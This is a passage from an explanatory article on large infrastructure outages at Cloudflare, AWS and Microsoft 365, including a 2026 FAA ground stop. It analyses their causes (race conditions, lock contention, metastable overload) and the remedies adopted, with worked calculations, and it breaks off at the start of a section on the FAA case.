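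The failure began at 8.47 UTC, and automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes later. Engineers reversed the change at 9.11, and traffic recovered within about a minute. Cloudflare first said the failure had affected 28 per cent of its web traffic, and later said 28 per cent of the applications behind its network. These are different measures, and the company did not explain the difference. It acknowledged that the safeguards it had promised in November would have helped but were not finished.

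### Speed and staging

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, set out the company's remedy, a plan called "Fail Small". It said that Cloudflare had released new versions of its programs in stages, first to employees' traffic, then to free customers and then to growing shares of the rest, and that the system could reverse a release automatically if something went wrong. But a change of settings reached 90 per cent of the servers within seconds.

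CrowdStrike made a similar distinction, stressing that its July file contained configuration data and was neither code nor a driver. But new data, like new code, can make a program do something it has never done before and so expose a latent defect. All three failures happened this way. Microsoft's certification of Falcon used the latest configuration files at the time of each test, so it could not cover files written afterwards.

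CrowdStrike (2024) explained that security products need frequent updates to stay ahead of new threats, and Prince made the same argument about the bot file. If a company takes a day to distribute a defence, some of its customers remain exposed for that day. Fast distribution also helps with repairs, because the system that spread Cloudflare's mistake in December spread the correction just as quickly.

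A rough calculation suggests what staging would have saved in July 2024, and what it would have cost. Suppose that CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed:

8,500,000 × 0.01 = 85,000 machines.

If it had then seen the crashes and stopped, the other 8,415,000 would have kept working. The price is a delay for every good update. With an hour's wait between stages, a rollout might look like this:

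| Stage | Share of machines reached | Machines reached | Delay for those added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 85,000 | none |
| 2 | 10% | 850,000 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 50% | 4,250,000 | 2 hours |
| 4 | 100% | 8,500,000 | 3 hours |

The average machine waits 0.09 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 = 2.39 hours. Whether that matters depends on what the update is for. CrowdStrike sent the July file to collect data on possible new techniques, so a short delay would probably have done no harm. In December, Cloudflare staged the urgent change, which was the larger buffer, but the outage came from another change that only turned off a tool. The November fault came from database maintenance. In all three cases, the change that did the damage could have waited an hour. Cloudflare acknowledged that near-instant deployment is useful but "rarely necessary".

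Even 85,000 crashed computers would take a lot of work to repair, so the first stage should be much smaller. A few dozen machines are enough to expose a file that crashes nearly every computer. Larger stages help catch rarer faults, but they can still miss some. If a fault affects one computer in 100,000 at random, there is a 43 per cent chance that none of the 85,000 would crash. Staging can also miss a defect that appears only under unusual conditions, as the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 showed.

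Someone still has to receive a staged update first. Cloudflare starts with its own staff and then its free customers, and Microsoft advises organisations to put their less valuable machines in the earlier groups. This is sensible, though free customers may object to receiving updates before paying customers.

The three-hour schedule would not suit a file that changes every five minutes, because 36 versions would be rolling out at once. Stages of a few minutes might have been enough for Cloudflare, whose automated checks detected both faults about three minutes after the errors began. A program can also reject a file it cannot read and keep using the previous one, without delaying updates. In November, Cloudflare would then have had a slightly outdated list of bot traits but no outage.

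### What changed, and whether it has held

CrowdStrike corrected the defect within days. By 27 July 2024, it had added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list and another that compares the number of fields when engineers build the software. It also introduced staged releases for its content files, let customers choose when and where to receive them, and hired two outside firms to review its code. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) called the scenario "now incapable of recurring". That is credible for this mismatch, but it is little evidence that a different defect won't cause a similar failure.

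Microsoft now requires its security partners to release updates in stages and monitor the results, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). David Weston, a Microsoft vice-president, said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that companies that fail the requirements lose their partner status and the access that comes with it. Microsoft also planned to give partners a preview of a new platform for security products in July 2025, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Updates in Name of Windows Resiliency* (2025). CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that much work remained before a robust security product could do without the kernel entirely. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well CrowdStrike's own staging has worked since then, because a bad file caught in the first stage seldom makes the news.

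On 20 February 2026, one of the improvements in Cloudflare's plan caused an outage of 6 hours and 7 minutes. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Engineers had replaced a risky manual process for removing unwanted addresses with an automated task. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explained that the task requested the address blocks awaiting deletion but left a value blank, so the server returned every block and the task began to delete them all.

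The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace it would have finished about two and a half hours later. The damage was limited because the task worked through the list gradually. No automatic health check intervened, because Cloudflare had not yet deployed that part of the plan for this system. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) observed that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure, although the impact looked smaller than that of the earlier failures. A change that replaces a dangerous process needs the same staging as any other change.

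Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the work was complete, a month after its target date. A new tool releases settings in stages, watches the results and reverses them if necessary. Cloudflare wrote that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. If a new file is unreadable, the software now keeps the last good one. If there is no good one, it either lets traffic through or blocks it, as decided beforehand for each service. More than 200 employees practised using the emergency access routes in April, because Cloudflare's own security systems had slowed the repairs in 2025.

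The evidence since then is encouraging but limited. *Cloudflare* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking site outages.live, lists three limited disruptions in November 2026. The first affected seven Indian cities on 18 November, and the second caused errors in Brussels on 23 November. The third, on 26 November, affected the control panel and related services but not cached files or security at the network's edge. The notices give no causes, so it is unclear whether staging contained any of these faults or whether they were local from the start. Even a few quiet months would prove little, because before November 2025 Cloudflare had gone six years without losing most of its core traffic, despite having none of these safeguards for its settings.

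## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: two automatic processes collide

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on 20 October 2025 began during routine upkeep by automatic processes, whereas Cloudflare's outages that year began when engineers changed a permission or turned off a tool. Two copies of one AWS program were updating the internet address of a large database. One put an old list of addresses into use just before the other deleted it, which made the database unreachable. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but its services in Northern Virginia took almost twelve more hours to recover.

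### Why a database rewrites its own addresses

Computers on the internet reach each other through numerical addresses, while people and programs mostly use names. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses. Jacobson (2025), in *What is DNS?*, pointed out that the servers behind the unreachable websites were still running on 20 October, but other computers could not look up their addresses.

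The name that stopped working belonged to DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and uses to run many of its own services. AWS divides its data centres into regions, and the Northern Virginia region is called US-EAST-1. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how DynamoDB's addresses work in that region. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team added detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

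Each region has hundreds of load balancers, which share requests among the servers behind them. DNS answers each query with the address of one load balancer, chosen at random but weighted towards those with more capacity. The right weights keep changing as AWS adds servers, hardware fails and traffic moves. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in a region, too many to update by hand.

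AWS split the work between two kinds of program. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a text file listing which ones to use and with what weights. The Enactors apply the plans through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same job, each in a separate group of data centres, so the updates continue if one group fails.

### How the address came to be empty

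A *race condition* is a flaw that makes a result depend on the order in which two processes happen to act. Suppose a couple have £100 in a joint account, and each checks the balance before trying to withdraw £80. If one finishes before the other starts, the second check prevents an overdraft. If both check before either withdraws, both checks pass and the account ends up £60 overdrawn.

The Enactors had a similar weakness. Each one checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but only once, before it began working through DynamoDB's addresses. Only one Enactor at a time could change a given address, and the others had to wait and try again. The Enactors normally got fairly even turns, but this time one missed several in a row and fell far behind.

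The table shows what followed, with illustrative plan numbers.

| Step | What happened | Why it was normal | Plan in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor checked plan 110 and found it newer than the plan in force | Every Enactor makes this check | 109 |
| 2 | It waited while the Planner wrote newer plans and other Enactors applied them | Enactors take turns | 144 |
| 3 | Another Enactor applied plan 145 | Plan 145 was the newest | 145 |
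| 4 | That Enactor began clearing out very old plans | Route 53 might otherwise run out of room | 145 |
| 5 | The slow Enactor got its turn and applied plan 110 | Plan 110 had passed the check in step 1 | 110 |
| 6 | The clean-up deleted plan 110 | It was 35 plans out of date | None |

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region at 6.48 UTC, which was 2.48 a.m. in Virginia. If step 5 had come before step 3, plan 145 would have replaced plan 110, and the deletion would have done no harm.

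theburningmonk's *It wasn't DNS after all* called the DNS failure the first symptom and not the root cause. APNIC's *Is it really always the DNS?* (2025) similarly distinguished faults in DNS from automation that removes DNS data. Route 53 worked normally throughout, and correctly reported that the name had no addresses. Replacing DNS would therefore not have removed the danger, and Howard thought AWS would do worse if it tried.

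Ordinary testing rarely finds this kind of flaw. Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing the sequence of events that triggers it. After the outage, his team built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a computer check every possible order of events. The model showed that the original design was sound and that later changes to the code had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity (2025) noted that a model built at the design stage would therefore not have revealed the problem. To catch it, AWS would have had to keep checking the model against the code as engineers changed it.

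### Why the Enactors could not put it right

The Planner was still producing good plans, so the next update should have filled the empty address within moments, but a feature meant to make recovery easier prevented it. Whenever an Enactor changed the plan in force, it also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that engineers could quickly go back. The two changes formed a single transaction, so either both took effect or neither did. With no previous plan to point to, the program could not complete the transaction. All three Enactors ran the same program, so all three were stuck, as the two British flight-plan processors had been.

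Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argued that this halt was the real bug and that the race only exposed it, since deleting the record by hand would have caused the same long outage. The article also found no obvious reason why a missing previous plan should stop the program, and complained that Howard had spent only twelve seconds of an hour-long talk on the question. The criticism is persuasive, because a record can go missing in many ways and fixing the race prevents only one of them. Howard said that AWS would have recovered very quickly if the Enactors had kept running. AWS has not made clear whether the Enactors can now recover from an empty address by themselves.

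Engineers therefore had to repair the address by hand. The responsible team alone had received hundreds of alarms. One of them identified the cause, but the team needed 15 minutes to find it. The plans had long, random identifiers that tired people struggled to tell apart. Many of the repair tools also relied on a working Enactor, so engineers fixed some of them first.

Amazon's engineers identified the DNS fault by 7.38 and restored the address at 9.25. Some customers had to wait until 9.40 because DNS servers save time by storing recent answers, including the answer that a name has no address.

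### Twelve more hours

The outage next affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 management program holds a temporary record, called a lease, for each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. The program could not renew leases without DynamoDB, so they gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on physical servers without a lease.

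When DynamoDB returned at 9.25, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse". It is an example of the metastable failure described earlier. Engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 11.14 they began limiting new requests and restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. Every physical server had a lease again by 12.28.

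EC2 could now start virtual servers, but many of the new ones could not communicate. A separate program called Network Manager sends each new server its network settings, and it had a backlog from the hours when servers could not start. Delays grew from 13.21 onward and did not return to normal until 17.36.

The late settings then disrupted the Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads customers' traffic over their servers. Its health-checking system had brought new servers into use before their network settings arrived. As a result, checks on sound equipment alternately failed and passed, so the equipment was repeatedly taken out of service and put back. This switching overloaded the health-checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity, leaving some applications without enough for their traffic. At 16.36 engineers turned off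 the automatic failover, and the sound equipment returned to service.

By AWS's times, the outage divides into these stages:

| Main obstacle | Time on 20 October (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB had no address | 6.48–9.25 | 2 h 37 min |
| Physical servers had no leases | 9.25–12.28 | 3 h 3 min |
| New virtual servers lacked network settings | 12.28–17.36 | 5 h 8 min |
| AWS still limited requests for new servers | 17.36–20.50 | 3 h 14 min |
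| The last main services were recovering | 20.50–21.20 | 30 min |

The load-balancer trouble began at 12.30 and overlapped with the later stages. The whole outage lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, or 872 minutes, and the missing address accounts for 157 of them:

157 ÷ 872 = 0.18, or 18 per cent.

This understates how much a faster repair would have helped. Because the leases expired gradually, a repair within a few minutes would have left far fewer to renew and might have prevented the collapse. Some customers also waited much longer than the table suggests. Redshift, Amazon's service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but EC2 could not supply new machines. Staff restored the last of the affected Redshift systems at 11.05 the next morning.

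### Controls that depend on what they control

Howard's team had anticipated one circular dependency. Other AWS programs that need to take turns often use DynamoDB to record whose turn it is. The Enactors could not do that, because engineers might need them to repair DynamoDB. The team stored the record in Route 53 instead, and this part of the design worked well.

EC2 had no such protection. It needed DynamoDB to start servers, and DynamoDB runs on EC2 servers, judging by Howard's description of the Planner. This circular dependency did no harm in October because DynamoDB's own servers stayed on. If a fault had stopped them too, AWS might have needed DynamoDB to start the servers that DynamoDB runs on.

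Other AWS services had depended on DynamoDB for at least a decade. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in the same region in September 2015 that spread to services relying on the database. According to InformationWeek's *Amazon Disruption Produces Cloud Outage Spiral*, the failure affected 35 of the 117 services AWS then offered.

A control system can also share a network with the equipment it controls. After another outage in Northern Virginia, in December 2021, AWS (2021) explained that monitoring, internal DNS, authorisation and parts of EC2's controls all ran on one internal network. A fault in such a network can disable the monitoring tools engineers need to find it. Removing every dependency is impractical because each service would then need its own database and DNS. A more realistic aim is to make sure engineers can repair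 a service while it is down, and to practise doing so.

### Whether a second data centre or region helped

Spreading systems over several data centres in Northern Virginia, as cloud customers are often advised to do, gave no protection against the first fault, because every data centre there used the same name to reach DynamoDB. Later it could make matters worse, because the automatic failover removed capacity from load balancers that covered more than one group of data centres. Customers did better if they already had enough servers running and did not need DynamoDB.

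Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in a second region fared better, because they could still read and change those copies. The copies went out of sync with the tables in Virginia but had caught up by 9.32. To keep serving users, these customers also needed an application running in the second region and a way to send users there.

Some functions in other regions still relied on Virginia. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS control panel for regions outside Virginia. Redshift users in every region who signed in with AWS's central identity system could not run queries until 8.20, because a defect made Redshift look up their groups in Virginia. The customer support site switched to another region as designed, but many customers still could not open a support case. The site could bypass the system that held account details if that system did not respond, but on 20 October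 the system returned invalid data, which led the site to turn legitimate customers away.

The outage affected people who had never knowingly used AWS. Gergely Orosz reported in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that it kept British taxpayers from reaching the tax authority's website, interrupted a Premier League football match and stopped some internet-connected mattresses from working. Companies that used Atlassian's Statuspage could not update the pages where they tell customers about outages. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) found that even well-designed applications running in several regions failed if they depended on a service in Virginia. The company Parametrix estimated that US companies alone lost between $500 million and $650 million, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

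CU Boulder (2025) recommended going further and using several cloud providers. That would protect against a fault confined to AWS, but it means building and maintaining the same application on different systems, and the switch between them can fail too. Whether it is worth the cost depends on what an outage would do. Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025), put availability at 99.84 per cent over the year to 25 October and 99.95 per cent over five years. The downtime these figures imply is

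8,760 hours × 0.0016 = 14 hours in one year

43,800 hours × 0.0005 = 22 hours in five years.

This one outage accounts for nearly all of the year's downtime and about two-thirds of the five-year total. A language-learning app may be able to tolerate an average of four or five hours of downtime a year, but a hospital has to plan for a single 14-hour outage.

Of the 18 major outages for which AWS lists a public summary, 11 have Northern Virginia or "US East" in the title. This doesn't show that the region is badly run. AWS publishes a summary only when the impact is broad, and a fault in its most popular region will meet that test more often. Other regions also depend on Northern Virginia, so customers considering a move as a cheaper option have good reason to find out which functions would still stop if it failed.

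### What Amazon fixed and what it left unexplained

Engineers had turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every region by 12.38 on the day of the outage. Every region ran the same system, so the race could have happened in any of them. With the automation off, the existing addresses stayed as they were, which was safe for a while because DynamoDB adds capacity well before it needs it. The team had fixed the race by 22 October and had the automation running again worldwide by 28 October.

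AWS also announced changes to address the later faults, which prolonged the outage. It would limit how much capacity any one load balancer could remove when health checks fail. EC2 would slow incoming work when its queues grew long, and new tests would check that the leases could be recovered. AWS gave no dates for these changes in its summary.

The larger change is to divide DynamoDB into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers and have their own DNS management. This is a partition in the sense used earlier, because a deleted plan would then cut off only one cell. AWS had divided parts of DynamoDB this way before October, but not its DNS management. The work will take time, partly because customers have to update their own software.

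Howard's team also considered a slow path for routine plans and a fast one for emergencies, but Howard left the choice open. Most new plans came from changes that could have waited for hours, and with fewer plans the race would never have surfaced. However, engineers would seldom use the emergency path, and might discover a fault in it only when they needed it.

AWS published its summary within three days, but readers most often complained that AWS had not explained why one Enactor was so slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* made this point in November. Howard later conceded that "unusual delays" had been too vague, and explained the missed turns. Surfing Complexity called his talk the most insightful account of an outage that AWS had ever produced, but wished its lessons had included how to design systems that engineers can diagnose and repair more easily.

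The long recovery is harder to understand from what AWS has published. Howard discussed only DynamoDB, so the summary remains AWS's main account of the twelve hours after the address was restored. In it, AWS gives the order of events and admits that engineers had no procedure for restoring the leases, but does not explain why they had none or which remedies they tried during the nearly two hours before one worked.

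## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026: three conditions at once

For almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, many users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, could not open their mailboxes. A software defect from July, extra traffic from the meetings service Teams and a temporary shortage of servers had each done no visible harm alone, but together they made one server after another stop responding. Overload was the problem from the start, whereas in the Amazon outage of October 2025 the worst overload came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

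Microsoft's explanation changed as its engineers learned more. It first blamed the outage on a flaw in an earlier expansion of network capacity that a recent network change had exposed, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026). On 16 November Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president, posted a fuller summary on X. Microsoft published its final account, *Post Incident Report* (2026), on 20 November. This replaced the preliminary report, as 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) noted. Where Lamanna's summary and the final report differ, the final report is the better evidence.

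### A defect that appeared only under load

Users' devices reach Exchange Online through gateway servers, which accept connections and pass them on. In July 2026 Microsoft began updating these servers with a fix that contained the defect. Lamanna called the problem "lock contention", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

In software, a lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, such as a list of open connections, while other tasks that need it wait. The wait is too short to matter in light traffic, but in heavy traffic tasks can join the queue faster than they leave it, and the waiting tasks use up memory and processor time until the server stops responding. Extra processor cores make this worse because more tasks run at once and compete for the same lock. A newer, more powerful server could therefore fail under traffic that an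 older one would handle.

Microsoft had tested the fix in its laboratories mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, and with different traffic. The staged rollout then took several weeks to reach the whole world without exposing the defect, and the fix ran everywhere for more than three months without trouble. The defect depended on the load per server, which evidently stayed low enough throughout, so waiting longer between stages would probably not have helped. Deliberately overloading a few of the newest servers would have been a better test.

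### Extra traffic and missing servers

Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems of different design, so that services can switch between them if something breaks. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a summary in which Lamanna called them "independent and heterogeneous". At 1.07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out, and Teams automatically switched to the gateway that Exchange Online used, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. The switch kept Teams running, as intended, but added load to Exchange Online's gateway.

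Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, and several news reports repeated his explanation. In the final report, however, Microsoft attributes the reduction to "planned maintenance". IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was deploying the latest version of the service. The distinction matters because, when another service's traffic arrives unexpectedly, an operator can hurry to finish maintenance or postpone it, unlike a breakdown.

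The outage began at 16.20 UTC, about 15 hours after Teams had switched. It was 11.20 a.m. in New York and 8.20 a.m. in California, and North American traffic was at its peak. The final report lists the peak as one of three operating conditions and treats the defect separately. Lamanna described the same events, but his three factors were the defect, the Teams traffic and the missing capacity. The peak is the least surprising of all these factors because it comes every working day.

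### How three harmless conditions add up

An example shows how the conditions combined. Its numbers are invented, except for the missing 14 per cent, which comes from Microsoft. Suppose 100 servers evenly share a daily peak load of 60 units. A sound server can carry 1.0 unit, but the defect stops any server carrying more than 0.82. Moving Teams to this gateway adds 12 units.

| Situation at the peak | Load | Servers | Load per server | With the defect |
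|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | Holds |
| 14 servers out | 60 | 86 | 0.70 | Holds |
| Teams traffic added | 72 | 100 | 0.72 | Holds |
| Both at once | 72 | 86 | 0.84 | Fails |

Without the defect, the servers would have kept working in all four situations, because 0.84 is still below 1.0. The defect and the extra load were therefore each harmless without the other.

The example also explains the 15-hour delay. With 14 servers out, the fleet can carry 86 × 0.82 = 70.5 units. Overnight traffic stays below that, so the fleet doesn't fail until morning. It would have held with 88 servers, each carrying just under 0.82 units, but not with 87, each carrying about 0.83. An engineer watching the service an hour before the collapse might have seen nothing wrong.

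It is tempting to call such a coincidence freakishly unlucky, but each of these conditions comes round again. Suppose that this much capacity is out one day in 10, that Teams moves over one day in 50, and that five days in seven are working days. If the three are independent, they coincide on

1/10 × 1/50 × 5/7 = 1/700 of days,

or about once in two years. (These rates are invented too.) A defect that stays in place for 100 days would then have a 13 per cent chance of meeting the coincidence. Over two years the chance would be about 65 per cent. A rare combination becomes likely if nobody finds the defect, and a defect that causes no trouble gives nobody a reason to look for it.

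### From one server to other regions

When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's automatic load redistribution sent that server's users to the servers still running. On 12 November, those servers were already close to the point where the defect would stop them.

In the example, the 86 servers carry 0.84 units each. Real servers never share work exactly evenly, so some reach their limit first. If ten stop, the other 76 carry 0.95 each. Once 15 have stopped, the remaining 71 carry slightly more than 1.0, which is too much even for a server without the defect. The defect only has to stop the first 15 servers, because ordinary overload can then stop the others.

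Extra capacity would have saved the remaining servers, so this was a cascade. It also resembled a common-cause failure, because the same defect had lowered the limit of many servers at once. Mixing software versions would have helped less than one might expect. Even if half of the 86 servers had been free of the defect, those 43 would soon have had to carry all 72 units, or 1.67 each, and would have failed too.

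More than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding in less than two hours. The final report limits that figure to North America, although Lamanna's wording suggested it covered the whole fleet, according to IBTimes UK and El Cronista (2026).

Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units, grouped by region, and the boundaries between them should have contained the failure. Lamanna said they did not, "due to a separate issue", which he did not describe. According to IBTimes UK, the final report says that traffic moved to other regions once North American capacity had run out. The redirected traffic may have spread the overload to those regions, but it is unclear whether this was the issue Lamanna meant.

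Suppose that a second region, where it is already evening, has 100 servers carrying 40 units. If 20 units arrive from North America, each server carries 0.60 units and everyone gets an answer. If all 72 arrive, each server has to carry 1.12 units, and the second region fails as well. Sending traffic abroad is therefore a good response to a small failure but dangerous when the failure is large. A partition that blocked the transfer would have left North American users without email but kept the other region working.

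### Why restarted servers failed again

Engineers restarted failed servers and let traffic back in, and the servers stopped responding again, Mynavi News reported. The example makes the reason plain. If ten servers return while 72 units of work are waiting, each receives

72 ÷ 10 = 7.2 units,

almost nine times what the defect allows and seven times what a sound server could carry. The real load was probably higher still, because people and their email programs keep trying to connect.

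This is a metastable failure, a term that Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They distinguished three states. A stable system recovers by itself once a temporary overload passes. A vulnerable system also works normally, but a large enough shock will push it into the metastable state, where the overload sustains itself. Many operators knowingly run vulnerable systems because stable ones need more spare equipment.

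By late evening in the example, Teams has moved away and demand has fallen to 30 units. Only 20 servers are still running, so each would have to carry 1.5 units. The extra traffic and the morning peak have both gone, but the fleet can't recover, even though it carried twice as much work on a normal day. Bronson and colleagues argued that engineers tend to blame the trigger for such an outage, while the real root cause is the feedback that sustains it. Their argument fits this case well, because correcting the July defect removes only one way of starting the cascade. A power cut that disabled enough servers could also start it.

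*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Lexiang Huang and colleagues, 2022) searched public incident reports for the same pattern and found 22 cases at 11 organisations, including at least four of 15 major Amazon cloud outages over a decade. The pattern therefore recurs, but these numbers can't be used to estimate how often, because companies choose which incidents to publish. The paper distinguishes feedback that adds work, such as repeated requests, from feedback that reduces capacity. Microsoft seems to have had both, because servers kept dropping out while unanswered requests accumulated.

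The way out is to hold traffic back until enough servers are running. The next table continues the example with 72 units of demand.

| Servers running | Safe load with the defect | Load to hold back | Safe load after the fix | Load to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 63.8 | 10 | 62 |
| 40 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 40 | 32 |
| 72 | 59.0 | 13.0 | 72 | 0 |
| 88 | 72.2 | 0 | 88 | 0 |

Correcting the defect makes little difference at first. With ten servers running, engineers would have to turn away 89 per cent of the load without the fix and 86 per cent with it. The fix matters more towards the end, when it allows full service with 72 servers instead of 88. In practice, engineers would want some margin above either number.

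### Twenty-four hours of repair

Microsoft took three hours, until 19.20 UTC, to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers and not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista. The two are easy to confuse because both raise the load on each working server. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, later called the response a "fog of war" in an internal memo that Reuters reviewed. Engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and diagnostic data was scattered over several tracking systems.

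The usual remedy for a bad change is to reverse it, and Microsoft had tools for that, including feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code off without a new release. Lamanna said that these tools could not quickly undo a change that was several months old. Engineers instead had to write an update that restored the earlier code. Each server then needed five steps:

1. Take it out of service.
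2. Restart it from its failed state.
3. Install the update.
4. Restart it again.
5. Return it to the pool.

Microsoft's automated recovery could not cope with so many failures at once. Engineers worked through large groups of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time. They also limited the amount and type of traffic that reached the repaired machines, changed how they distributed it, and added virtual machines, Mynavi News reported. Users regained access gradually, and letting them back faster would probably have prolonged the outage.

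At 7.20 UTC on 13 November, engineers reversed the July change on part of the capacity. Microsoft said the impact ended at 16.10, after 23 hours and 50 minutes, and declared the incident resolved at 4.15 the next morning.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier than Exchange Online because, unlike Exchange, they could move to the other gateway. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, but calendars and other features that needed Exchange data did not.

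### What users lost

Email has its own fallback, because Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours. The outage lasted ten minutes less than that, and Microsoft extended the period to 48 hours, which gave it time to clear the backlog. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reported that some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and that the senders received failure notices. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) stated that no email was lost, but that is true only of business email.

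Some security checks also weakened. Safe Links, which checks web addresses in messages before opening them, had trouble completing its checks. Some users may have seen an option to skip the check, depending on their employer's settings. Letting users skip it is a way of failing open, and it leaves the decision to someone who probably can't judge the danger. Another feature was delayed in removing malicious messages after delivery because it lacked current threat information.

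Hospitals were less able to wait for service to return. In Britain, some cancelled operations, staff turned to paper records, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for cancer, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). A hospital network in Toronto declared an infrastructure emergency. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online reporting, and the National Police Chiefs' Council told people with urgent concerns to telephone. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion, but any such figure is rough because people can make up some delayed office work the next day. Most of the known harm was disruption, but a late cancer referral could have lasting effects.

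### What Microsoft plans to change

Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a fault, according to Windows Central. It also plans to distribute traffic differently so that one server's failure does not bring down the next. These measures address the spread of failures as well as the July defect, so they should help against other triggers too.

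Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reported that an internal programme called Code Red adds faster recovery and load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the rest get an answer. In the example, the 86 servers can carry 70.5 of the 72 units, so early load shedding would have saved the whole fleet by refusing only 1.5 units, or about 2 per cent. But engineers who did not know about the defect would have set the limit near 1.0, and the servers would have failed before any shedding began. The control would need to respond to signs of trouble, such as lengthening queues, as well as to a capacity measured in a laboratory.

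Microsoft wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour, but Jason Henderson, who runs the division responsible for these services, acknowledged that the company was not yet meeting that standard. He also wants to deploy urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection, although one recent urgent fix took five or six days. That second goal will be hard to combine with caution, since several weeks of staged rollout had failed to expose the July defect, though faster deployment would have helped to distribute the repair.

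Silver's memo also relayed Lamanna's remark that the gateway component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". A company can take small, brief failures as evidence that its safeguards work, when they may only show that the load was low enough that day. Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began, and it plans to improve its automatic notices by the end of 2026. Other steps run into 2027, and some have no date, according to 365Fanatic.

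## The US ground stop of November 2026: one router floods a national network

The Microsoft 365 outage ended at about 11.10 a.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026. A little over four hours later, for an unrelated reason, American air traffic controllers began to lose radio and radar signals. A contractor had connected a new router at a remote site in Arkansas, and needless connection attempts flooded the network that carries those signals. The FAA halted departures nationwide until the evening, the longest such stop since September 2001. The network's own equipment produced the load, whereas Microsoft's servers had failed under real work from users.

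### Old and new equipment on one network

Controllers at the FAA's 22 en route centres direct high-altitude aircraft, often far from the centre. They rely on radars and radio stations at remote sites, which the FAA's telecommunications network connects to the centres. The contractor L3Harris owns and maintains the network. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, complained that this ownership prevented him from cancelling it, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

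The older parts use time-division multiplexing, which gives each connection a fixed, recurring slot on a copper line. Modern networks cut data into packets that share a line, and routers send each packet towards its address. A device has to translate between the two where they meet, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*. L3Harris was installing translating routers from Juniper Networks, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns. These routers replaced Cisco models made in 2001, which the FAA said should have been removed in 2006.

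The change involves more than 3,600 routers, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris had installed 400 of the new ones and put 69 into operation. Air traffic control must keep running during the work, so old and new equipment must work together for years. Delaying the work is also risky. The copper line in Arkansas was due to be discontinued, and the FAA blamed outdated infrastructure for the Dallas stoppage of September 2025. American Airlines alone cancelled more than 530 flights on the first day of that stoppage, CBS News reported.

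### From El Dorado to 17 control centres

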